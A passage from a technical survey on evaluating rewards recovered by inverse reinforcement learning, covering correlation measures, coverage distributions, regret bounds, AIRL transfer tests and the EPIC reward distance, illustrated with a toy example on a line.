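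LFIRL chooses b by keeping the squares of the resulting rewards small on the data and requiring a value of zero in states where the task has ended. This convention is reasonable, but a true reward need not follow it. On the line, R and half of A fit the same expert equally well, but their correlations with R are 1 and 0.15. The correlations that Chen and colleagues report therefore depend both on how well a method recovered the expert's preferences and on whether its convention matches the way somebody wrote the true reward.

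For the mazes, Chen and colleagues also trained a new policy on the recovered reward and measured how often it reached the goal:

| Maze | Pearson | Spearman | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (UMaze) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | 31% |

The large maze has the highest Pearson correlation and the lowest success rate. Larger mazes are also harder to learn, so the reward may not have caused all of the failures. Separating the two causes would require the success rate of a policy trained on the true reward in the same maze. Still, a user cannot tell from a correlation of 0.84 whether the resulting policy will work.

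Chen and colleagues do not state how many state-action pairs they sampled or which policy generated them. They evaluated all nine methods on the same pairs, so the comparison is fair for that sample. But the line example shows how much the correlation, and even the ranking of two rewards, can depend on where the pairs are sampled.

### Visited and unvisited states

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) observe several agents that act in the same environment but have different rewards, such as users of one recommender system. For each agent, they compute one correlation over the states it visited and a separate one over "off-support" states, which only other agents visited.

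Before computing correlations, they remove the effect of shaping by requiring the average reward over all actions in each state to be zero. They prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount, only one reward that explains an agent's behaviour meets this requirement. They put the true reward in the same form. On the line, the actions are the possible landing points, so the average is over x′. The potential that makes this average zero turns R into −x′² + 1/3 and A into −2x′² + 2/3. A is then twice R, and its correlation with R rises from 0.15 to 1. B only shifts by a constant, so its correlation with R stays at 0.15. Uniform sampling now separates the harmless A from the harmful B, if there are enough draws to hit the band.

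Their method assumes that a few shared patterns, combined in different proportions, describe the action preferences of all agents. An agent's reward in a state it never visited can then come from the behaviour of others who did. The main comparison is with a method that fits each agent separately. The table gives the Pearson correlation on off-support states for eight agents, averaged over ten runs:

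| Environment | Decisions per agent | Shared patterns | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 100 | 0.88 | −0.11 |
| Highway driving | 500 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Four rooms with coloured objects | 100 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Four rooms with coloured objects | 500 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Recommender system | 100 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Recommender system | 500 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

In the highway task, a separate fit to 100 decisions gives a reward that is slightly negatively correlated with the true reward on off-support states. With 500 decisions, the separate fit does nearly as well as the shared method. In the recommender system, five times as much data hardly helps. The simulated users lose interest in a topic after a certain number of clicks, and their preferences keep leading them through the same part of the state space, so more data from them covers few of the missing states.

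The highway result may also be partly due to how Tran and colleagues define off-support states. A highway state consists of 25 numbers, most of them continuous, so two agents will rarely record the same one. They count a state as off-support for an agent if only another agent recorded it, even if the first agent passed through an almost identical one. A fit that is good near the recorded states will therefore do well on many off-support states too. The test would be stricter if it sorted states by their distance to the nearest state in the agent's own data.

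Neither correlation includes states that no agent visited, and Tran and colleagues say they do not claim recovery there. If no agent had entered B's band, the band would have gone unnoticed on both sides of the split.

Tran and colleagues also connected the off-support correlation to behaviour. They changed the recommender to show each user's favourite topic less often, planned a new policy for each recovered reward, and measured each policy's true return as a percentage of the best possible. The change pushed the policies into states the users had rarely visited. For each additional 10 percentage points of time spent in off-support states, policies based on separate fits lost 17.6 points of return. For the shared method, the estimated change was a gain of 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3. So the errors that the off-support correlation detected did reduce return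 once the change in the environment moved the policy into the states where they occurred.

### Agreement at the top

Even in an unchanged environment, an agent that maximises a recovered reward moves towards the states where that reward is highest. A correlation over the whole sample can be high despite errors in those states, so *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports top-share agreement.

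They study language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human preferences scores the responses. Their method infers a reward from two versions of a language model, one from before this training and one from after it. For each prompt, it combines one response from the trained version with four from the earlier version, and a network learns to pick out the response from the trained version. The network's score is the recovered reward. To test the method, Beigi and colleagues used five existing reward models, each in turn as the true reward:

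| Reward model | Spearman | Pearson | Pairs in the same order | Overlap of the top 10% | Loss of true reward after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 0.10 |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 0.13 |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 0.16 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 0.26 |

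(The paper's introduction claims a correlation ρ of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only RM-Ultra reaches that figure on Spearman.)

The overlap at the top is higher than the roughly 63% to 70% that Pearson correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 would imply if the two scores were jointly normal. The recovered rewards are unusually accurate for high-scoring responses, which matter most for optimisation. But B also has an overlap of 90%. An error that affects 1% of the sample can change at most a tenth of the top 10%, however harmful it is, so a checker worried about rare errors should also report the overlap for the top 1% or less.

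All four measures put the five reward models in the same order, so the experiment contains no case in which the top share reveals a problem that the correlations miss. The last column, which gives the true reward lost when Beigi and colleagues trained a new language model on the recovered reward, also follows this order. This is evidence that correlation predicts performance, but it comes from only five cases and from favourable conditions. The new model ended up very close to the RLHF-trained model whose responses were used to fit the reward, so the optimisation did not take it far from the data.

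The method determines the scores of responses to each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect which response the network picks, or what a language model should do, since the model doesn't choose its prompts. But constants that differ between prompts can lower a correlation computed over all prompts together, just as shaping lowers the correlation of A. Comparing only responses to the same prompt avoids this.

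### Small average error, large regret

Every measure so far is an average or count over a data distribution, but regret depends on the transitions made by two particular policies, the best policy under the true reward and π̂, the best policy under the recovered reward. As in the error bound for grids, regret is at most the amount by which the recovered reward underestimates the value of the first policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of π̂. Each amount is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average error on that policy's transitions, with later transitions weighted less.

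A checker measures the average error ε on the transitions in the data, which differ from those the policies make. If neither policy makes any transition more than C times as often as it occurs in the data, the average error along each policy's path is at most Cε, and the regret is at most 2Cε/(1 − γ). When C is large, a small ε doesn't guarantee low regret. Optimisation tends to make C large because it steers π̂ towards transitions with a high recovered reward, including those whose reward is high only by mistake.

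Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term error-regret mismatch for low error on the data combined with high regret, and attribute it mainly to this shift in distribution. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution.

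The bound above shows how both statements can be true in a finite world. If every transition has a probability of at least p in the data, then C is at most 1/p, and the regret must be small once ε is small compared with p(1 − γ). But for any fixed ε, some data distributions make a tempting transition so rare that even a gross error in its reward adds less than ε to the average error. A test error below 0.01 therefore guarantees nothing about regret unless one also knows how rare the rarest relevant transitions are.

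In a continuous space there is usually no smallest probability p, so the guarantee no longer holds. On the line, the best policy under the true reward stays at the single point 0, which uniform draws hit with probability zero, so no finite C exists. A guarantee then needs another assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error can change between neighbouring states.

Lowering the spike or narrowing the band can make B's average error as small as one likes without reducing the damage. The spike attracts the agent as long as it is higher than 0, the largest value of B elsewhere, so a height of 0.01 does as much damage as a height of 10.

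| Height of spike | Width of band | Average absolute error | Pearson | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 299 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0073 | 0.97 | 299 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.9997 | about 30,000 | 7.2 |

So the original B had a low Pearson correlation only because its spike was so tall. With a low spike, the correlation is nearly perfect even when the sample includes the band, although the agent still loses 7.2 out of a possible 10.

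### Random, expert and mixed samples

The coverage distribution determines which of these errors can appear in a sample. Three common sources are random states or actions, the expert's trajectories, and a mixture of the two. On the line, Pearson correlation is undefined for a perfect expert's trajectories, since the true reward is zero at every step. Suppose instead that the expert aims for 0 but its landing positions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

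| Source of draws | Pearson of A | Pearson of B | Chance that 100 draws miss the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Noisy expert | 0.04 | 1.00 | practically 100% |
| Half uniform, half noisy expert | 0.19 | 0.20 | 61% |
| Half uniform, half the best policy for the reward under test | 0.19 | −0.66 | 0% |

Sampling states from the expert gives the worst results, with a perfect score for the harmful reward and almost zero for the harmless one. The band is more than eight standard deviations from where the expert aims, so no realistic number of samples will include a state inside it. These samples do show whether the recovered reward is accurate along the demonstrated behaviour, which is useful if the learned policy will stay close to that behaviour.

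Uniform draws reach the band, but in larger systems, most combinations of, say, 14 joint angles and speeds may be impossible to reach, so much of the measured disagreement could be irrelevant. Sampling random actions instead of random states avoids impossible transitions but may not reach states far from the start. In mountain car, an agent that pushes left and right at random rarely builds enough speed to leave the valley.

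A mixture covers both the expert's region and some of the rest, but with fewer draws in each. On the line, half the draws go to a region where B is already correct, so a 95% chance of at least one draw landing in the band takes 598 draws instead of 299. Pooling the two halves can also make a crude reward look better than it is. A reward of 1 within 0.3 of the middle and 0 elsewhere has a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with R on the mixed sample, largely because it separates expert draws from most of the others. Among the expert draws alone it is almost constant, so it cannot distinguish a good landing from a slightly better one. Reporting separate figures for each source, as Tran and colleagues do for visited and unvisited states, would reveal this.

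The composition of the data used to learn the reward also matters. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports experiments with rewards learned from preferences in finite worlds and continuous control tasks. The mix of trajectories affected how badly a new policy trained on the learned reward could fail.

In the last row of the table, half the draws come from the best policy for the reward being tested. For A, this policy stays at 0, which is best under both A and R. For B, it stays in the band, so half the sampled transitions have a recovered reward of 10 and a true reward of −0.72, and the correlation turns negative. For the low, narrow spike, the correlation falls from 0.9997 under uniform sampling to 0.14, because the policy goes to the spike however small it is. If the true reward is available as code, draws from this policy are the most useful addition to a sample, but they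 require training a policy on the recovered reward. If that training fails to find the spike, the sample will miss it too.

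## Training a new policy on the recovered reward: the transfer tests of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Anyone who trains a policy on the recovered reward can also skip the comparison of reward values and score the policy itself:

1. Train a policy π̂ on the recovered reward.
2. Run π̂ and compute J(π̂), its expected return under the true reward.
3. Subtract this from J(π*), the expected return of the truly best policy.

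*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) calls the result the expected value difference. It equals the regret if training finds the best policy for the recovered reward. Scaling and shaping leave the best policy unchanged, so the rewards don't need to be aligned, and on the line this check accepts A and rejects B. The evaluator also doesn't have to choose a coverage distribution, because the policy determines which states count.

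Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and trace it back to Ng and Russell's first IRL experiments. Levine and colleagues extended it to environments not seen during learning. Their main test was a grid of 32 × 32 squares with coloured objects. Squares near objects of two particular colours had a positive reward, and squares near only one of them had a negative reward. Other colours had no effect on the reward. They learned a reward on one grid, then computed the best policy for it on that grid and on four others with the objects rearranged. A reward based on the wrong colours can produce good behaviour on the original grid by coincidence, but is unlikely to do so on all five. With 16 or more demonstrations, the rewards learned by their method led to policies that performed as well as those from the true reward.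 The best policy can be computed exactly on a grid this small, but in a continuous space it has to be found with an approximate learning algorithm, whose mistakes affect the score.

Recent continuous-control work still uses true return as the score. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) updates a recovered reward after every new sample of expert behaviour and reports the true return relative to the expert's. Its method scores 0.99 on balancing a pole, 0.68 on mountain car, 0.50 on a running robot called HalfCheetah and 0.80 on a hopping robot. The best scores among the five rival methods are 0.95, 0.25, −0.23 and 0.80, respectively.

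These figures are averages over all training episodes. A score of 0.50 could come from a method that started matching the expert halfway through training or from one that never got beyond half the expert's return. The scores are for the controller used during training, in the same environment, so they do not show whether the reward would work elsewhere.

A ratio of returns also depends on where the reward's zero is set. On the line, the expert's return is 0, so the ratio is undefined. In mountain car with −1 per step, a car that takes twice as long as the expert gets a ratio of 2. One rival in Ghanem and colleagues' mountain-car test has a slightly negative score, which a ratio of two negative returns cannot produce, so the test must have used a different formula or reward. Subtracting a random policy's return from both returns before dividing removes the dependence on the zero point.

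In another experiment by Ghanem and colleagues, a moving target infers the reward of a radar that is chasing it. They let the radar act on the recovered reward and added up the true reward it earned, which was 925 for their method and 423 for the best competing method. Comparing the recovered and true rewards directly would also have been feasible, because both depend only on the three coordinates of the displacement between radar and target, and a grid with 100 points per coordinate has a million points.

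### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the change of environment the centre of the test. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy together with a classifier that estimates the probability that an action came from the expert and not from the policy. The classifier has a prescribed form,

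D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s and f is a neural network. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). This is f plus a bonus for varied behaviour. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the classifier can do no better than D = ½ everywhere. Then exp f = π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

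For a Boltzmann-rational expert, this logarithm is the action's advantage, its long-term value minus the value of the state. An agent that maximises it will imitate the expert. But the advantage already includes the consequences each action had under the old dynamics, and Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled.

The result that potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics assumes that the shaping term depends on the state where the agent actually lands. A reward that depends only on the state and action instead has the landing state under the old dynamics built into it. On the line, choosing a point a originally meant landing at a, so one can write reward A as −2a² + 4.5a − 5x. Reversing the controls means that choosing a lands the agent at −a. An agent at −1 that chooses 1 then receives 7.5, the reward for a jump from −1 to 1, but it lands at −1 again and can repeat this forever.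 This is the best policy under the rewritten A, and its regret is 10, the maximum. If A instead uses the actual landing point x′, the best policy still goes to 0 and the regret is zero.

To remove the entanglement, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second network, h, learns the shaping term, so only g is kept as the recovered reward after training. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the current state, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

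This works because the reward depends only on the current state. If two such rewards lead to the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour, their difference must have the form γf(s′) − f(s) for some function f of the state. This difference depends only on s, so f must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. If every pair of states is connected by a chain in which neighbouring states share a predecessor, f is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

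The chains can fail to connect, as on a board where every move goes from a black square to a white one or back, so no square leads to both colours. With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 0.9 on black squares and −1 on white ones then has no effect on which moves are best, because its total depends only on the starting colour. If a later version of the game allows standing still, the agent can stay on a black square and collect the extra 0.9 at every step. Fu and colleagues note that this problem does not occur in their test environments.

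### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran a small test in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where acting in state 0 gave a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, up to a constant. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage function. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each recovered reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy from the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

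In the first continuous test, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led to policies that reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

For the other test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The undamaged ant had run sideways, so the reward must have encouraged more than the expert's original movements. The ant did not move forward with any of the alternative methods.

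| Method | Ant benchmark without transfer | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | 461 | −45 (state-action), −43 (state-only) |
| GAIL | 1,359 | −59 |
| AIRL, state-only | 1,089 | 130 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,538 | 316 |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns a policy but does not recover a usable reward. It scored higher than state-only AIRL on the ordinary ant and far lower on the disabled one. However, Fu and colleagues ran GAIL's old policy on the disabled ant without retraining, so this comparison also reflects the benefit of retraining. AIRL with a state-action reward is a better control because it was retrained on the disabled ant, where it still failed. It scored 1,239 on the ordinary ant, higher than the state-only version, so testing only in the original environment would have favoured the wrong reward.

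GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, already performed poorly on the ordinary ant, and restricting its reward to the state made almost no difference. Its low scores are therefore not evidence of entanglement.

The state-only restriction hurts performance when the true reward depends on actions. On the HalfCheetah benchmark, it lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. This is probably because the standard reward for this robot includes a penalty for effort, which a function of the state alone may not be able to represent. The guarantee that a state-only reward transfers to new dynamics does not apply to such tasks.

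### False failures and false passes

On the disabled ant, the state-only reward led to a score of 130, against 316 for the true reward. Fu and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for both, so the algorithm is able to find a better gait. But the recovered reward may be wrong, or it may be right and harder to optimise. The expected value difference combines the two:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π̂*)] + [J(π̂*) − J(π̂)],

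where π̂* is the best policy for the recovered reward and π̂ is the policy that training actually produced. The first bracket is the regret and the second is the effect of imperfect training.

Gleave and colleagues describe false failures, in which the reward is right but the algorithm fails to optimise it. Reward A can cause a false failure on the line. A planner that considers only the next step chooses x′ to maximise −2x′² + 4.5x′ and goes to 1, the end of the line. It stays there and loses 1 a step under the true reward, so a harmless reward gets the worst possible score. Looking two steps ahead and then replanning is enough for the planner to go to 0. In general, planning over H steps leaves the shaping term γᴴΦ(s_H) in the total, so a plan can score higher by ending in a state with a high potential.

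Comparing returns under the recovered reward can reveal such a failure. If the expert's return is higher than the trained policy's, training has not found the best policy for that reward. Under A, for example, the one-step planner starting from 1 collects −25, while the expert collects −5. If the trained policy does better than the expert under the recovered reward but worse under the true reward, the recovered reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order. This happens with B, where staying in the band is worth 100 and the expert's behaviour is worth 0. For the disabled ant, the same comparison between the AIRL policy and the one trained on the true reward would help explain the gap.

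The second bracket can also be negative, because failing to optimise a wrong reward can improve the true return. An algorithm that never finds B's band will settle at 0, and its expected value difference will be zero instead of 7.2. Comparing recovered returns doesn't reveal the problem either, since the trained policy and the expert both get 0. A stronger algorithm might find the band later, when someone uses the reward in practice.

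Even with perfect optimisation, a wrong reward passes if the test never reaches the states where the reward is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can go to one of three places, A, B or C, and the user prefers them in that order. A recovered reward that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

A transfer test detects this mistake only if it makes the right change. Blocking A reveals it, but blocking B or C does not, because the agent still goes to A. With three places, one can block the agent's choice and see where it goes next. A continuous space allows infinitely many changes, and testing each one requires training another policy. Fu and colleagues tried one new maze and one new body. Their maze also inspired the experiment Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC, a distance between rewards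 that can be computed without training a policy.

### When the exact reward is unnecessary

These false passes matter less if the environment will not change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount, comparing policies does not require the exact reward. If the expert is Boltzmann rational, one can use the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, log π(a|s), as the reward.

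Suppose the expert goes left 75% of the time and right 25%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.29 and −1.39. Their difference, 1.10, is how much more going left is worth in the long run, in units of the expert's noise level. The true reward differs from the expert's log-probability, log π(a|s), only by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. Any two policies therefore differ in value by the same amount under log π(a|s) as under the true reward.

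This is a stronger result than having the same best policy. An expert of this kind, choosing between A, B and C, goes to B more often than to C, so log π(a|s) ranks all three places correctly. The ranking can still come out as A, C, B if there are too few observations of B and C, or if the expert always goes to A.

However, AIRL also recovers log π(a|s) when its reward may depend on the action. This reward ranks every policy correctly in the original maze but leads the agent into the wall in the new one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the same exception, noting that the choice among equivalent rewards matters when the dynamics or the discount change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

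Making that choice requires information that the behaviour does not contain. The paper's method takes as input a known average reward in each state, for some chosen distribution over actions. In the simplest case, a "do nothing" action has a known reward of zero. The average can also come from a separate data set that records outcomes but not actions. In a simulation with 20 actions, the mean squared error of the recovered reward fell from 0.44 with only the zero-reward action to 0.21 with 5,000 trajectories of such data. Unlike AIRL's restriction, this method allows rewards that depend on actions, but the accuracy of the recovered reward is limited by the accuracy of the outside information.

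### Low regret with a poor reward

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) report both regret and reward error for an experiment on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The expert acted in a source environment, and the policy had to work in a target environment with different dynamics, discount and noise level. To choose among equivalent rewards, they fixed the reward of giving no treatment.

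The table compares three methods. Modular recovers the reward and then plans in the target. Coupled solves both problems together, which reduces the effect of errors in the source fit on the target. Coupled-Offset starts from the Modular solution and learns a joint correction. The results are for 2,500 source episodes and the lowest noise level in the target, averaged over 10 data sets with 10 training runs each. Both errors are mean squared errors.

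| Method | Regret in the target | Error of the source reward | Error of the target action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.63 | 5.41 |
| Coupled-Offset | 0.168 | 18.62 | 3.26 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 4.76 | 3.17 |

Coupled-Offset has more than three times the reward error of Modular but slightly less regret. The same pattern appears at the two higher noise levels. Coupled and Coupled-Offset look equally good on regret alone, although one has about four times the reward error of the other.

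Hao and colleagues trace the large error to the no-treatment action. The method calculates each treatment's reward by subtracting a value for no treatment in the same state, so an error in that value shifts the rewards of all seven treatments by the same amount. This preserves comparisons between treatments but distorts comparisons with no treatment. The mean squared error of the no-treatment value was 489 for Coupled-Offset and 122 for Coupled.

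Coupled-Offset's low regret also does not show that its reward is good enough for planning, because its policy comes from action values that the method estimated jointly with the reward. These values are more accurate than Modular's. Testing the reward on its own would require running a separate planner on it in the target environment and measuring the regret again.

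## EPIC: a distance that ignores harmless differences, tested on a moving point mass

Training a new policy takes hours, and the policy's score mixes errors in the reward with failures of the learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the two reward functions directly. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts both rewards to a standard form that contains no potential shaping, then correlates them over a sample of transitions. Rewards that differ only by positive scaling and shaping have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 1.

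### Removing the shaping

The rewriting step is called canonicalisation. It uses a distribution over states, D_S, and a distribution over actions, D_A:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

Inside the averages, S and S′ are independent random draws from D_S, and A is a random draw from D_A. The second term is the average reward for leaving s′ with a random action and landing in a random state, multiplied by the discount. The third term subtracts the same kind of average for leaving s. The last term is a constant that centres the result.

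On the line, the true reward is R = −x′² and the harmless reward is A = −2x′² + 4.5x′ − 5x. The table shows the formula applied to A for a jump from one end of the line to the other and for the jump back, with D_S uniform.

| Term | Jump from −1 to 1 | Jump from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 7.5 | −11.5 |
| Plus 0.9 × average for leaving the landing point | −5.1 | 3.9 |
| Minus average for leaving the starting point | −4.33 | 5.67 |
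| Minus 0.9 × overall average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Canonical A | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Canonical R | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The two jumps differed by 19 under A but now have the same value, as they do under R. Canonical A is twice canonical R for every jump.

To see why this works for any potential Φ, write Φ̄ for its average under D_S. Shaping adds these amounts to the four terms:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′)
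- −γΦ̄ + Φ(s)
- −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄

Everything cancels as long as S and S′ have the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Canonicalisation also does not change the optimal policies, because the correction terms are a constant plus a shaping term whose potential is the average reward for leaving a state.

In the canonical reward, the average reward for leaving any state is zero. Tran and colleagues imposed a similar condition before computing their correlations, but that condition depends on the dynamics. EPIC draws the next state from D_S whether or not the agent could reach it, so the canonical form stays the same when the dynamics change.

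The distance does depend on the discount. When A is canonicalised with γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, a term of −0.45x′ remains and the distance from R is about 0.20. With γ = 0.5, the distance is about 0.52. These nonzero distances are correct, because A leads to different behaviour at those discounts. The checker therefore has to use the discount of the agent that will be trained on the reward.

Canonicalisation also removes the difference between rewarding the state the agent is in and rewarding the state it reaches. On the line, −x² and −x′² have no correlation when both points are random, but the canonical form of −x² is 0.9 times that of −x′², so the distance between them is 0. Without canonicalisation, a state-only reward from adversarial IRL could fail a comparison with a true reward like the one on the line because it rewards each state one step later.

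### From canonical rewards to a distance

EPIC then takes a third distribution, the coverage distribution D over whole transitions, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on it. The distance is

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This Pearson distance equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after each has been shifted to mean 0 and scaled to variance 1. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Because of the square root, small distances require very high correlations, with a distance of 0.1 corresponding to a correlation of 0.98 and a distance of 0.01 to 0.9998.

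With uniform coverage on the line, A is at distance 0 from R, so EPIC accepts it. The harmful reward B, with its spike around 0.85, still has a correlation of 0.15 with R. This puts it at distance 0.65, so EPIC rejects it.

D determines which transitions count in the comparison, while D_S and D_A are used only to compute the averages that cancel the shaping. On the line, changing D_S affects neither result, and changing D to a noisy expert that never lands in the band brings B's distance down to 0. When the two rewards differ by more than shaping, D_S and D_A can also affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues show for finite spaces that an error in one transition changes the correction terms in proportion to the probability of drawing its action from D_A and its landing state from D_S, and they therefore argue for choosing broad distributions. With 100 states and four actions, all equally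 likely, an error of 10 in one transition changes the correction by at most about 0.025.

The EPIC distance can detect differences between rewards that a test of trained policies misses. Two of the rewards that Gleave and colleagues defined on a 3 × 3 board, Path and Cliff, lead to the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, so a policy test under that condition would treat them as equivalent. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour along the top row, with a penalty of 1, to avoid the risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4.

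### Estimating the distance from samples

In a continuous space the averages are integrals, which EPIC estimates from two samples:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution D.
2. Draw N_M pairs of a state x and an action u from D_S and D_A.
3. For each transition and each reward, compute R(s, a, s′) + γ · mean R(s′, u, x) − mean R(s, u, x), where both means run over the N_M pairs. The constant last term of the formula can be left out because correlation ignores it.
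4. Compute the correlation between the two lists of N_V numbers and convert it to a distance.

The checker evaluates both reward functions at the same points, including combinations that nobody observed.

Shaping cancels exactly in this estimate, however small the samples are. Substituting γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into the third step leaves (γ² − γ) times the mean of Φ over the pairs, which is the same for every transition. Reward A therefore gets a distance of 0 from R even with a single pair, provided the checker uses the same pair throughout. Only the averages of the non-shaping parts need a large N_M.

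B also gets a distance of 0 whenever none of the N_V landing points lies in the band. The second sample can't help, because B's averages are the same for every starting point. A sample of 4,096 transitions almost never misses the band, but it misses the low, narrow version of the spike (height 0.01, width 0.0002) about two times in three. Even with unlimited samples, that version's distance from R is only 0.012, although its regret is still 7.2. Canonicalisation solves the problem that A posed for correlation, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare errors.

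Another drawback of the third step is that it needs R(s′, u, x) for a randomly chosen x that the agent may be unable to reach from s′ in one step. A later paper, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), argues that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. A log of scored transitions is also not enough for this step, because it contains no score for the jump from s′ to x.

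### Two baselines and a point mass

Gleave and colleagues had no established direct distance to compare with, so they built two.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. Shaping changes the return of an endless episode by −Φ(s₀), which is constant if all episodes start in the same state but can vary otherwise. If an agent on the line jumps to a uniformly random point at every step, the ERC distance between A and R is 0 with a fixed start, but 0.53 with a uniformly random start, nearly as large as the 0.65 for B. Shaping can make the distance too large or too small, with no limit on the error. Adding the same very large potential to two opposite rewards brings their ERC distance close to 0, because the starting state then determines almost all of the return.

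Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all scaled and shaped versions of the first reward for the one closest to the second, measured by average difference over the coverage distribution. It then divides that distance by the distance from the second reward to the nearest pure shaping term, which carries no information about the task. Without the division, doubling the second reward would double the distance. Searching over versions of both rewards would not fix this, because the search could shrink both towards zero until they met. NPEC is not symmetric. In a two-state example by Gleave and colleagues, it is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. Outside small finite worlds, the search also requires training a neural network for the potential by gradient descent, which may stop at a poor solution.

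The first continuous test was PointMass, in which an agent accelerates left or right on a line and tries to reach the origin. The state is a position and a velocity. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, while the dense reward adds shaping based on the distance from the origin. A third reward is the negative of that distance. Gleave and colleagues also included versions with a quadratic penalty on acceleration. The coverage distribution came from an agent that chose random accelerations.

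EPIC put the equivalent sparse and dense rewards less than 0.001 apart. For such a pair, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. The correct NPEC distance is 0, so the entire 0.58 comes from a failed search. ERC's 0.56 comes from the random starting states, as it did on the line.

The next table gives the computing time for all 25 comparisons among five rewards. The last row gives the estimated time to train policies on the same rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

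| Method | Time | Random seeds | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, two samples of 4,096 | 17 seconds | 3 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, two samples of 32,768 | 1 h 52 min | 30 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 min | – | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 h 16 min | 3 | 0.316 |
| Training policies | 4 h 6 min | 3 | – |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the time for NPEC is 31 hours.) EPIC evaluates the reward for every combination of the two samples, about 17 million in the quick version and a billion in the full one. This takes little compute for a small network on a point mass, but it would take more for a reward that runs a large model on camera images.

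ERC did better than EPIC at comparing running and backflip rewards in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, the distance for uncorrelated rewards, whereas ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of movement. ERC's main weakness, its sensitivity to shaping, did not matter here because the rewards had similar shaping.

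### Learned rewards in a maze

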